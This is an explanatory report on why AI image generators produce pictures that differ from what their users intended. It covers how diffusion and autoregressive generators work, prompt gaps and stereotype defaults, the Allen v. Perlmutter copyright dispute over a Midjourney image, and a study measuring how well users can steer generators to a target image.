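# Why AI-generated images miss what their creators intended, and the work of correcting them

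## How a request becomes an image, and where the creator's intention is lost

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tools in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Some of those people accept whatever the generator produces, but others have a definite picture in mind, and the first result often looks good without matching it. They reword the prompt, try again, choose among variants, regenerate part of the image, or leave the generator and repaint the image by hand.

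The creator's intention is what they want the picture to be. Measuring a result against it is awkward because it includes details the creator has not put into words and others they have not yet decided.

Suppose a café owner wants a picture for the front of a menu. The owner imagines an old red upright bicycle against a whitewashed wall in late sun, seen directly from the side, with bare wall above it for the café's name. The owner types "a red bicycle leaning against a wall". This specifies the bicycle, its colour and its posture, but leaves out the whitewash, the sun, the angle and the bare space.

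### From seven words to a picture

First, a text encoder, which is itself a neural network, converts the seven words of the prompt into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). Everything after that works from these vectors. In Stable Diffusion and many later generators, the next stage is a process called diffusion.

Developers train a diffusion model on a large collection of pictures with captions. They compress each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$, and spoil it with random noise:

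$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ measures how far the spoiling has gone. The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix, with less picture and more noise as $t$ grows, until hardly anything of the picture remains. A neural network receives the spoiled grid, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the guess and the true noise. A network that can guess the noise can also guess the picture underneath, since rearranging the equation gives

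$\hat{z}_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)) / \alpha_t$

Generation works in reverse, starting from a grid of pure noise. At each step, the network uses the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 28 steps in the experiments that Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) describe in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. After the last step, a decoder expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

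The starting noise comes from a random-number generator, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. The café owner would get the same picture again by reusing the prompt, seed and settings. Using the same prompt with a new seed produces a different image, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The prompt therefore allows many pictures, and the seed determines which one is generated.

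To find out when in those 28 steps details such as the wall's material are settled, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using only the generator's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. Some questions concerned things stated in the prompt, and others concerned things it left open, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a" (it was dark green). Accuracy on the stated things hardly changed from step to step, while accuracy on the unstated things tended to rise. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, and colours, textures, clothing and hair became much more readable later. A correct early answer shows that the information is already present, but a wrong one may only mean that the language model failed to extract it, so the order is better established for the early details than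 for the late ones. For the bicycle picture, this suggests that the camera angle and lighting settle in roughly the first fifth of the process, and the plaster's texture afterwards. In ordinary use, the owner sees none of this and cannot intervene.

### Generators built on language models

Since 2025 several companies have merged the image generator with a language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced a generator inside GPT-4o, then the company's main language model. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI described this generator as autoregressive. An autoregressive model predicts image tokens in sequence, much as it predicts the words of a sentence, basing each on the prompt and the tokens so far. A decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. Purely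 autoregressive models do not use denoising, as *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) points out, but chance still affects the image because the program normally draws each token from a probability distribution.

Some models mix these designs. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) sorts combined text-and-image models into autoregressive models, hybrids that write text token by token but make images by diffusion, and models that denoise discrete tokens. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a hybrid that runs diffusion inside the language model. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 is closer to the older pattern. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a language model that can also process images encodes the request, and a separate diffusion network does the denoising.

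For some of the most widely used generators, nobody outside the company knows which design the model uses. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* that OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes Google's image models as built on Gemini.

The more important change for the café owner is that many systems now rewrite the prompt before making an image. *Lens* (2026), which presents a text-to-image model, includes the instructions for a separate language model that turns the user's input into a fuller description. The rewriter may add "reasonable visual details" where they make the image concrete, but must not introduce important new objects or change the meaning. HunyuanImage 3.0 uses a single model both to refine and rewrite the prompt, in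 a "thinking" phase, and to make the image. It can also choose the image's proportions from context. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to turn a basic prompt into a worked-out image.

This helps a user who has no particular wall in mind, but it can introduce an error for the café owner, who wants a whitewashed one. A rewriter could expand the seven words into a paragraph with reasonable details such as weathered brick, ivy and cobblestones. Even if the image model then followed that paragraph exactly, the whitewashed wall would have been lost before denoising began.

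In *The Infinite Index*, Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues (2023) compared prompting to searching, with the prompt as the query and the model as an infinite index. They noted one difference, which is that a search engine can return no results, while a generator returns a picture for every conceivable prompt. Nothing warns the user when the picture isn't what they intended, so they have to judge it by eye. As the researchers describe it, the user then either adjusts the prompt until the result is satisfactory or gives up after a few tries.

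### Why the result differs from the intention

Software designers had long worked with two "gulfs" from the psychologist Donald Norman: the user may not know how to make the system do something (execution), or may not be able to interpret what it did (evaluation). In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) added a third, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model needs to produce a good result. They divided it into an intentionality gap, an instruction gap and a capability gap. They wrote about language models, and their leading example was a toast for a friend's retirement party. But the problem also applies to image tools, and Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) draw on the same idea in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*.

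**The goal is not settled.** The café owner may never have thought about whether the bicycle has a basket. Someone who paints a bicycle or writes a toast by hand answers such questions along the way, but someone who states a goal and receives a finished product has to start by evaluating it, without having formed a standard of their own. This is the intentionality gap. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hiking enthusiast who asks for "an app icon for hiking" but has not yet chosen between a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail.

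Users are not at fault for starting without a settled goal. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of still-life drawing in which artists who handled and rearranged the objects produced work that experts judged more original. Problems arise when the first attempt arrives ready-made, because people tend to fixate on an initial solution and make local improvements to it. Those with the vaguest intentions may fixate most. This makes successes hard to count, since a satisfied user may have wanted that image from the start or may have adjusted their goal to fit it.

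**The user cannot find the right words.** A user may know exactly how the light should fall but have no phrase for it, or may have a phrase that the model's training has tied to something else. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the instruction gap and observe that slight changes of wording can produce significantly different outputs. Wen and colleagues write that users do not know how the model interprets prompts, and that the system does not have access to what the user really wants.

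Training captions give some idea of which words are likely to work. For HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent's team generated captions of about 30 to 1,000 words using a scheme with separate fields for shot type, lighting, atmosphere and composition. A photographer can describe a picture in similar terms, such as "low-angle shot, raking light", but a café owner who wants the picture to feel like the street outside at closing time probably can't.

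**The request is beyond the model.** Subramonyam and colleagues define the capability gap as a user not knowing how to set out a task so that the model can accomplish it. An image model can also do a task badly however the user words the request. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* lists small text among the model's weak points, often blurry at the lower resolution. If an owner wants the day's dishes legible on a little chalkboard beside the bicycle, that picture may be outside the model's producible set, which is all the images it can generate. Or the picture may be in that set, but the owner fails to reach it. This second problem is one of steerability, which is how well a person with a definite goal can get a model to produce the best image it can generate for that goal.

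These cases look alike to the user, who sees a wrong picture and no explanation. Liu and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that users are often unsure whether a mismatch reflects their own input or a limit of the model. Rewording the input is sensible in the first case but a waste of time in the second.

### What the prompt leaves open

An image can also miss the creator's intention because the prompt leaves details out, as every prompt does. This can happen even when the creator has decided every detail, could describe each one, and is using a model that could follow the description. The generator has to fill in whatever the prompt omits. If the prompt doesn't give the colour of a wall, for example, the generator still has to make it some colour.

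*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls the filling-in attribute hallucination and distinguishes it from getting a requested attribute wrong. Adding a wicker basket that nobody mentioned to a bicycle is attribute hallucination, while making the bicycle blue when the prompt asked for another color is a failure to follow the prompt. Another of the paper's examples is "a wedding cake", which may come out tall, tiered and white every time.

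Some of these details come from the noise, so they vary with the seed. Others hardly vary, because the training images mostly show the same version. *DIMCIM* (2025) measured how often particular attributes appeared in generated images and in a large set of training images, and found the two highly correlated. For example, ceramic bowls were common in both and wooden bowls were rare. However, a plain request for a bird did not produce flying birds, even though they were fairly common in the training images.

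*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong these defaults are for social stereotypes, using 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. One prompt left an attribute open, one asked for the stereotypical version and one asked for its opposite. When the prompt left the attribute open, the model Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. Those figures overstate how common such defaults are in general, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype.

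More surprisingly, a default can override an explicit instruction as well as fill in what a prompt leaves out. In scenes where all three sample images had shown the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, while explicit requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. Of the images made for the opposite, 31% still showed the stereotype. Qwen-Image, for example, produced a man in every sampled image when the prompt was for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

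Better models may fix this problem for explicit requests, but the same study gives little reason to think they will for unstated details. Of the four models that Dai and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the open prompts most often, in 99.6% of its images, but it also had the highest stereotype score, about 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model can follow every word of a prompt and still miss the creator's intention, because the prompt left part of it out.

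### Ten unstated details: an illustrative calculation

A little arithmetic shows how fast small omissions add up. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose ten details matter to the café owner and none of them is in the prompt: the whitewash, the late sun, the side view, the bare space above, and six more. Suppose each comes out acceptably with probability 0.8, which is generous. If the details are independent of one another, the chance that all ten are right in the same image is

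$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$

or about 11%. If each new seed is also an independent try, the owner needs $1/0.107$, or about nine tries, on average. Averages flatter the process somewhat. After nine tries there is still a 36% chance of having no fully acceptable picture, and it takes 21 tries to bring the chance of success above 90%.

The 11% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the details are independent. Real details occur together. Late sun, for example, brings long shadows and warm colours. If all ten details succeeded or failed together, the chance of a perfect image would be 80% rather than 11%. If some of them conflicted, for example because training images with bare walls are mostly shot at noon, the chance could drop well below 11%, even to zero.

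Longer prompts help because they leave fewer details to luck. If the owner names five of the ten details and the model includes them every time, the chance of getting all ten right rises to $0.8^5$, or 33%, and about three tries suffice. But if all ten are left to luck and one runs against a strong default, appearing in only 5% of images, as the opposite of the stereotype did with the open prompts of Dai and colleagues, the chance is $0.8^9 \times 0.05$, or about 0.7%. The owner then needs around 150 tries, which is too many for regenerating to be practical.

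The same assumptions also explain why people would rather edit a near miss than start over. With ten details, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, an average image has two errors. If the creator could fix those two and keep the other eight details, two edits would replace about nine fresh attempts. This works only if each edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, since otherwise details that were already right could become wrong.

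### Refinement, fine-tuning and post-editing

The work of correction takes three forms that people often run together.

Refinement means changing an image step by step with the generator itself, through new prompts, selection among variants, or edits. In one such edit, inpainting, the user marks a region and the generator regenerates it, while the rest of the image is meant to stay the same. Users can also supply a reference image with the prompt to show the model a subject, style or layout that is hard to describe in words. Companies have been adding such tools quickly. With Images 2.5, OpenAI introduced comments that users place directly on the image and a feature for sketching the layout by hand, and said that the model had become better at changing only what the user asks for. These methods change the model's input but leave the model and its defaults as they were.

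Fine-tuning an image model means training its weights further on chosen images, such as an illustrator's own drawings. This can shift a default that refinement would otherwise have to counteract one picture at a time, but it requires assembling the images and running the training.

Post-editing takes place outside the generator. The café owner, or someone the owner pays, opens the picture in an image editor and retouches it, repaints the wall, or redraws the bicycle using the generated version as a guide. The edited picture can fall outside the model's producible set, so the little chalkboard can list dishes legibly. How much can be corrected depends on the editor's skill and time, and many people turned to a generator to avoid needing either.

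## Théâtre D'opéra Spatial: 624 prompts for one picture

In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He applied for copyright registration that September without mentioning AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office learned from news coverage that he had used it and asked him how he had made the picture. In his answers, and in the lawsuit he brought after the Office refused registration, Allen described spending more than a hundred hours, by his own estimate, trying to get a particular picture out of the generator. Almost all of this account comes from Allen or his lawyers, who had an interest in winning the copyright.

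### How Allen made the picture

The U.S. Copyright Office's brief of 16 January 2026, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes the steps by quoting the administrative record, the letters and exhibits on which the Office based its decision. Allen entered text prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He then chose one image and used the "variations" feature, which makes four more images similar in style and composition. From these he picked one as "acceptable". With 624 prompts and one use of variations, that comes to 624 × 4 + 4 = 2,500 images.

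Allen finished the picture by raising its resolution with Midjourney's own upscaler, using Photoshop to fix what he called "cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts", and enlarging it again with a separate program, Gigapixel AI. According to the Office, the subjects, poses, composition and lighting of the final picture are nearly identical to those of the image Midjourney produced.

Allen (2024) calculates the hours in *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* rather than taking them from a log. He allows one minute for Midjourney to generate each grid and an average of ten minutes for him to study it, so 624 × 11 = 6,864 minutes, or 114.4 hours. He says the studying took between 5 and 15 minutes per grid, which would put the total between 62 and 166 hours. The figure leaves out the time he spent composing prompts and working in Photoshop. His account of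 the last steps differs a little from the one in the record. He puts Gigapixel before Photoshop, and says he used Photoshop to add elements as well as to refine the image.

Allen describes the picture he wanted in two ways. In one passage, he first envisioned women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera on a stage, with an audience watching and a large circular window behind. In another, he wanted women with "orbs for heads" staring through a portal in the centre of the hall. A helmet can look like an orb, but singing to an audience and staring through a portal are different scenes. Perhaps his lawyers were writing loosely, or perhaps his goal changed as he looked at results, as Subramonyam and colleagues would expect of someone who starts from a general idea and sees finished pictures immediately. His attorney told the examiner that Allen accepted the image because it attracted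 him aesthetically and was "similar to what he intended to create". It is unclear how much of that similarity came from Allen revising the picture and how much from his intention changing along the way.

### The Office's argument and Allen's replies

The Office did not refuse because Allen had used AI, or because it thought the picture unoriginal. It refused because he claimed the whole picture, including the part Midjourney had generated, and would not exclude that part. Its case for saying that he did not author the Midjourney image runs roughly as follows:

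1. The author of a work is the human being who controls its expression, meaning the particular form that an idea takes.
2. Prompts convey ideas.
3. Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions for carrying out those ideas.
4. Random noise and the model's training settle most of what a viewer sees.

So Allen did not control the expression in the image, and he had to exclude it from his claim.

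**Authorship as control.** The U.S. Copyright Office relies on a 1989 Supreme Court case that generally defines the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". That person need not do the physical work. In one case the Office cites, a man who assembled maps and directed a printing firm "in specific detail" could be the author of the composite map, since the printer only had to transcribe what he had decided. But a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not its author, and neither was a home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished floor plan. Control in this legal sense means deciding the details that appear in the work, not just wanting, paying for or approving the result.

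Allen's main reply is that copyright requires very little creativity. His motion for summary judgment, as described in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), relies on a Supreme Court ruling that the required level is "extremely low". It also relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Court held that a photographer could be the author of a photograph even though a camera had produced it. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Judge Learned Hand, who went further in 1921 and found the author's "personal influence" in every photograph, however simple.

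The low bar does not help Allen much, because the U.S. Copyright Office never said he had fallen short of it. The dispute is over whose creativity the image contains. The comparison with photography is a stronger argument, but the Office has a good answer to it. In *Sarony* the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Even then, a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, an appeals court found that the piggyback pose, the clothing and the church against a blue sky were outside the photographer's protection. If Allen is like a photographer, he owns the parts he decided, and he still has to identify them.

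Allen told the examiner that his prompts specified the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, degree of realism, use of colour, composition, and style or era. The Office considers all of these ideas and compares a prompt to a brief for a commissioned artist. A collector who rejects several attempts before accepting one has not painted the picture. The Office also gives the example of a user who asks a language model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user has chosen the topic and style, but the machine determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

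Allen answers that he had a specific image in mind, and that the hundreds of revisions are evidence of "intentionality" as well as effort. But he has never disclosed the prompts, so nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got. He compares disclosing them to explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive afterwards. He also feared that the examiner would treat the prompts as a skills test, and would classify them as "idea" anyway. Withholding them may have been a sensible legal strategy, but without them "composition" could mean three singers to the left of a round window, or it could mean "wide shot". The Office points out that Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the placement of the lights. He probably left most such things open, though the Office is inferring this from a general description and not from the prompts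 themselves.

The U.S. Copyright Office relies on Midjourney's own documentation to explain how the system treats instructions. Midjourney told users to concentrate on the main concepts and avoid long lists, because the system "works best with simple, short sentences". It warned that the model does not understand grammar or words as people do, that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and that "anything you leave out will be randomized". It suggested details such as "soft" lighting, "muted" colour and a "calm" mood, but any combination of these could fit many different pictures.

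Allen hardly disputes this. He says that some elements of his prompts were missing from the images, and that he had to emphasise them in later prompts. He compares himself to a film director repeating instructions to a cameraman, and notes that the record number of takes for a scene with dialogue is 148. The comparison supports the Office's case at least as much as his own, especially since he adds that a director in his position would likely replace the cameraman.

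A cameraman remembers the previous take, but nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. The Office mentions this difference only in a footnote. According to the Office, Allen could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. (The variations feature is a partial exception, since it carries over some of an image's style and composition.) Any learning was therefore Allen's. He says that he noted the effect of each word and its position, and developed a "writing technique". If he could predict what a word would do, he had some real control, because he could use it on purpose, but the record contains no test of his predictions.

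**Noise and training data.** The U.S. Copyright Office supports this part of its case with examples of prompts and the resulting images. Midjourney's documentation showed twelve images for "celadon owl pitcher". All are green ceramic owl-shaped pitchers, but their shapes, shades of green and eyes differ. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears gave four images, but more than one bunny had its ears up, another had only one ear, and not all looked happy. A longer prompt described an elderly woman as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The woman in the result is not elderly, the setting is generic science fiction, and Midjourney added a viewscreen that was not in the prompt.

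These examples mix two kinds of failure. The owls differ only in things the prompt left open, as anyone should expect with a three-word prompt. The high-eared bunnies and the younger woman are failures to follow the prompt. A litigant selected all of the examples, and none comes from Allen's own work. The bunny and the hologram come from the file on an earlier case about a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The examples are good evidence that short prompts left most of a picture undecided in the Midjourney of that period, but weaker evidence about what a practised user could do with a long one. The Office's fallback argument is that any written description of a complex image, however long, will omit important elements. That seems correct and doesn't depend on the examples.

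Allen replies that accident has always been part of art. He cites Jackson Pollock's drip paintings and a 1951 appeals court remark that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the result as his own. The Office responds that the slip was the engraver's own work, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. Allen conceded in his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make one its owner.

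The Office also says that randomness does not in itself bar registration, and only illustrates how much of the expression came from somewhere other than the user. If Allen had fixed the seed, he would have removed chance altogether, but he still would not have chosen the gowns.

### What 624 prompts can show about control

In 1991 the US Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which hard work alone could earn a copyright. The Office therefore had no need to ask whether Allen's 500th grid was closer to his goal than his 50th, and it didn't, so its decision is not a finding about how well Midjourney responds to its users. The 624 prompts are compatible with both the Office's view, that Allen lacked control and had to keep trying until something acceptable turned up, and Allen's own view, that he was determined to realise one particular image.

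A rough calculation shows how little it settles. Suppose that none of Allen's revisions helped, and that each of the 2,500 images was an independent draw. The first section's invented café owner had a 0.8 chance of getting each unstated detail right. At that rate, one success in 2,500 images is what we would expect if about 35 details had to come out right together, since $0.8^{35} \approx 1/2{,}500$. But ten details would do almost as well if two of them ran against strong defaults and appeared in only 5% of images:

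$0.8^8 \times 0.05^2 \approx 1/2{,}400$

Women in Victorian dress with globes for heads might well be a case of this kind. But Allen's revisions may have helped a great deal. He may have had most of the picture after 100 prompts and spent the other 524 on refinements that few viewers would notice. He may also have stopped because he was tired, and he describes himself as only "somewhat satisfied" with the final grid. Telling skill from luck requires a target known in advance and a comparison with repeated tries of an unchanged prompt, and the record has neither.

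Allen's most interesting argument about control takes up only one sentence of his complaint. He says that if different training data had led the model to produce different outputs, he would have kept revising until he got the outcome he wanted. This is a fair description of one ordinary kind of control. A driver in a gusting wind controls the car by noticing and correcting each deviation. Similarly, someone who rejects every image without a round window controls whether the final picture has one.

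But selection works only for the features the person is checking, and only to the extent that the image generator can produce them. With different training data, Allen might still have ended up with women in Victorian dress in a space-age opera house, but the women, their dresses and the light would have been different. Presumably he would have accepted that picture too, because it had the features he cared about.

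The legal notion of control is a poor guide to whether people get the pictures they intend, because it depends on who decided the details a prompt leaves open, and creators often don't need to consider those. Someone who wants any handsome owl pitcher and gets one on the first try has what they wanted, but no authorship of its details. The home builder in the floor-plan case may have received exactly the house he wanted. Conversely, someone might decide every element of a picture by hand and still be unhappy with how it looks.

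### The 2025 report and "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

In January 2025, while Allen's lawsuit was under way, the U.S. Copyright Office published its general position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, about half of them on whether AI outputs can be copyrighted. It concluded that, with "current generally available technology", prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output for copyright. Purely AI-generated material gets no protection, but an author's own work is protected if it is perceptible in the output, and using AI to assist human creativity does not forfeit protection. Whether a person has contributed enough depends on the case.

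The report discusses a Midjourney tool that lets users select part of an image and regenerate it with a modified prompt, a technique known as inpainting. The Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control the "selection and placement of individual creative elements". Some results, but not all, would therefore qualify for copyright.

A picture called "A Single Piece of American Cheese" soon qualified for copyright registration. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, began with a generated image of a face and regenerated parts of it, choosing among several candidates each time. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports "roughly 35 AI edits", and other accounts mention 35 inpainted elements. The Office at first refused the application for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent more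 evidence, including a time-lapse video of the work, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025.

The registration is narrower than the headlines suggested. Invoke (2025) says it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the individual parts. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) places the decision in a line of cases that treat AI images as material for a compilation. Similarly, the editor of an anthology can own the choice and order of the poems without owning the poems themselves. Invoke therefore has a claim to the placement of a slice of melted cheese on the figure's head, but not to the image of the slice itself.

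According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), Keirsey's editing took about ten minutes, and the finished picture does not look very different from the initial one. Allen estimated that his prompting took 114 hours. The Office granted Keirsey's application and refused Allen's, but the two men had asked for different things. Keirsey asked only for a limited registration. The examiner told Allen that he, too, had added "new creative authorship" in his edits, and offered to consider a registration limited to that. Allen declined. A limited registration would have left the underlying Midjourney image free for anyone to use, and when he sued in 2024, after the final refusal, he complained of an unauthorised reproduction for sale on Etsy.

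In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025), Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, calls the Office's distinction between prompts and inpainting false because inpainting also uses prompts. He thinks the test should be whether a person has made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means.

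Lee is right that the words typed into an inpainting tool are as imprecise as any other prompt. Keirsey could not dictate exactly how the cheese melted, just as Allen could not dictate the folds of a gown. But inpainting let Keirsey choose which part of the image to change. He could replace a part he disliked and keep the others, so his successes accumulated over 35 edits. Allen's new prompts mostly started again from noise, so trying to fix one thing put the rest of the image at risk. This difference in practical control does not depend on who worked longer or on whether the legal conclusion is right.

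### The case in court

Allen's case is before Judge William J. Martinez in the federal district court in Colorado, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. The last filing listed by the Artificial Inventor Project is Allen's reply of 27 February 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and no ruling had been reported by the beginning of December.

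The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. On 2 March 2026 it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but that dispute concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as the author, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Allen, by contrast, names himself as the author. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes that the *Thaler* courts left open how large a human contribution to an AI-generated work must be for copyright.

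Even a ruling would settle little about today's image generators. The court is reviewing whether the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal, which became final in September 2023, was reasonable and lawful on the record the Office had then. If Allen wins, the Office would probably have to reconsider his application, according to its own reading of the law. The case concerns the 2022 version of Midjourney, which Allen identifies as version 2. The Office expressly states that the case does not concern the newer models, released from early 2025 on, that can edit an image step by step on instructions in plain English. With those models, a user who dislikes one gown can ask for a different one, though other parts of the image may also change.

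## An experiment in reproducing images the model had already made

We can't tell skill from luck in Allen's record, partly because nobody else could see the picture he was aiming for. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, avoided this problem by supplying the target picture themselves. They had an image generator make a picture, then showed it to participants and gave each of them five tries to get the same generator to make it again. The generator could clearly make the picture, since it already had, but most of the results were poor.

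### Two gaps between the wish and the result

Suppose the café owner could score any picture from 0 to 10 for how well it suits the menu. The best conceivable picture scores 10. The best picture the model can make, with any prompt and any seed, scores 9, perhaps because the model can't render the lettering on the chalkboard perfectly. After an afternoon of prompting, the owner has a picture that scores 5.

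The owner is 5 points short. Only 1 of those points comes from the limits of what the model can make, which Vafa and colleagues call the producibility gap. The other 4 are the steerability gap, the difference between the best picture the model could have made and the one the owner got.

In their notation, $X$ is the set of all possible images and $S_m$ is the producible set of model $m$. A reward function $r$ gives each image a score for one user's purpose, and $h(m,r)$ is the image that this user ends up with. Write $r^*_X$ for the highest score of any image at all, and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the highest score within the producible set. Then

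$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = (r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}) + (r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r)))$

or, for the owner, $10 - 5 = (10 - 9) + (9 - 5)$. The equation holds trivially, because the right-hand side just subtracts a number and adds it back. It is useful because the two gaps have different remedies. Better training data or a better architecture may close the first. The second calls for a better way of telling the model what to do.

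The split also shows how a weaker model can serve someone better. A second generator might score only 7 with its best picture for the menu, but be so easy to direct that the owner gets to 6. Its gaps would be 3 and 1, and the owner should prefer it even though the first generator's best images are better. Common measures such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rates how realistic and varied a model's images are, would miss this advantage because they don't involve a user with a goal. Steerability alone is no better as a measure, because a model that could make only one picture would have a steerability gap of zero for every user but be useless to almost all of them.

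$h(m,r)$ depends on the user as well as on the model. A patient or practised person will end up with a better image than someone who gives up after two tries, so the steerability gap can vary widely between users of the same model. Any measured gap therefore applies to a specific combination of model, group of users and number of attempts.

### Why the target comes from the model itself

Measuring the steerability gap directly looks hopeless. A researcher would need to know what the user wants, which may be only half-formed, and then search billions of possible images for the one that fits it best.

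Using the model's own output as the target solves both problems. Call the target $x_g$. The participant's instructions are to get as close to it as possible, so the score of any image $x$ is

$r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$

where $d$ is how different the two images look to human judges, and is zero for identical images. The highest possible score is therefore 0, which the target itself achieves. Since the target is in the producible set, the highest score within that set is 0 too. The producibility gap is $0 - 0 = 0$, and what remains is

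$r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r)) = d(x_g, h(m,r))$

So the steerability gap is the difference people see between the target and the participant's image. On the café owner's scale, the model's best would now be 10 instead of 9, and if the participant's image scored 5, the whole five-point shortfall would be a failure of steering.

The participants did not know which of about 4.3 billion seeds had produced the target, so even the original prompt would have given them a different picture. Vafa and colleagues defend this by pointing out that ordinary users don't know the right seed either. Still, part of the measured gap consists of details that no wording could have controlled. One could find out how large that part is by running the original prompts again with fresh seeds and measuring how close those images come to their targets. The March 2025 version of the paper doesn't report this comparison.

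Two experiments tested how much random noise contributes to the gap between participants' images and their targets. The first restricted a single model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to three seeds, then two, then one. With fewer seeds, participants' images came closer to the targets, so the noise does account for some of the gap. But the restricted models also produced a narrower range of pictures and could not come as close to 50 images from other companies' generators. The second experiment let participants choose seeds as well as prompts, which made no significant difference. Average similarity was 0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without it on DreamSim, an automatic score designed to mimic human judgements of how alike two images are. This is unsurprising, because participants had 4.3 billion seeds to choose from and did not know which would help.

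### Five tries on ten models

The main study covered ten models: four versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two versions of Flux, and one model each from Ideogram and Luma Labs. The researchers made the target images by giving each model random captions from PixelProse, a dataset of detailed image descriptions. Each of the 277 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, tried to reproduce two targets, for a total of 554. They wrote a prompt, saw the result, and could revise the prompt four times. This produced 2,770 images. Separate groups of people then gave 18,550 ratings of the images and prompts.

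For each image, raters said how satisfied they would be if they had been trying to generate the target and had received that image instead. They were unsatisfied 60% of the time, with 27% of ratings "very unsatisfied" and about a third "somewhat unsatisfied". Another 30% were "somewhat satisfied", and 10% were "very satisfied". These figures cover early tries as well as final ones, so they probably understate satisfaction with the final images a little.

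Differences between the models were small. Images from Luma Labs' Photon-flash were the most similar to the target and those from DALL-E 2 the least. Bigger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family.

To test whether revising helped, raters compared each participant's first and fifth images with the target. They judged the fifth to be closer in 62% of cases. If revision had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. It would be 62% if revision reliably helped 24% of participants and did nothing for the rest, whose fifth image would be closer half the time by chance ($0.24 + 0.76/2 = 0.62$).

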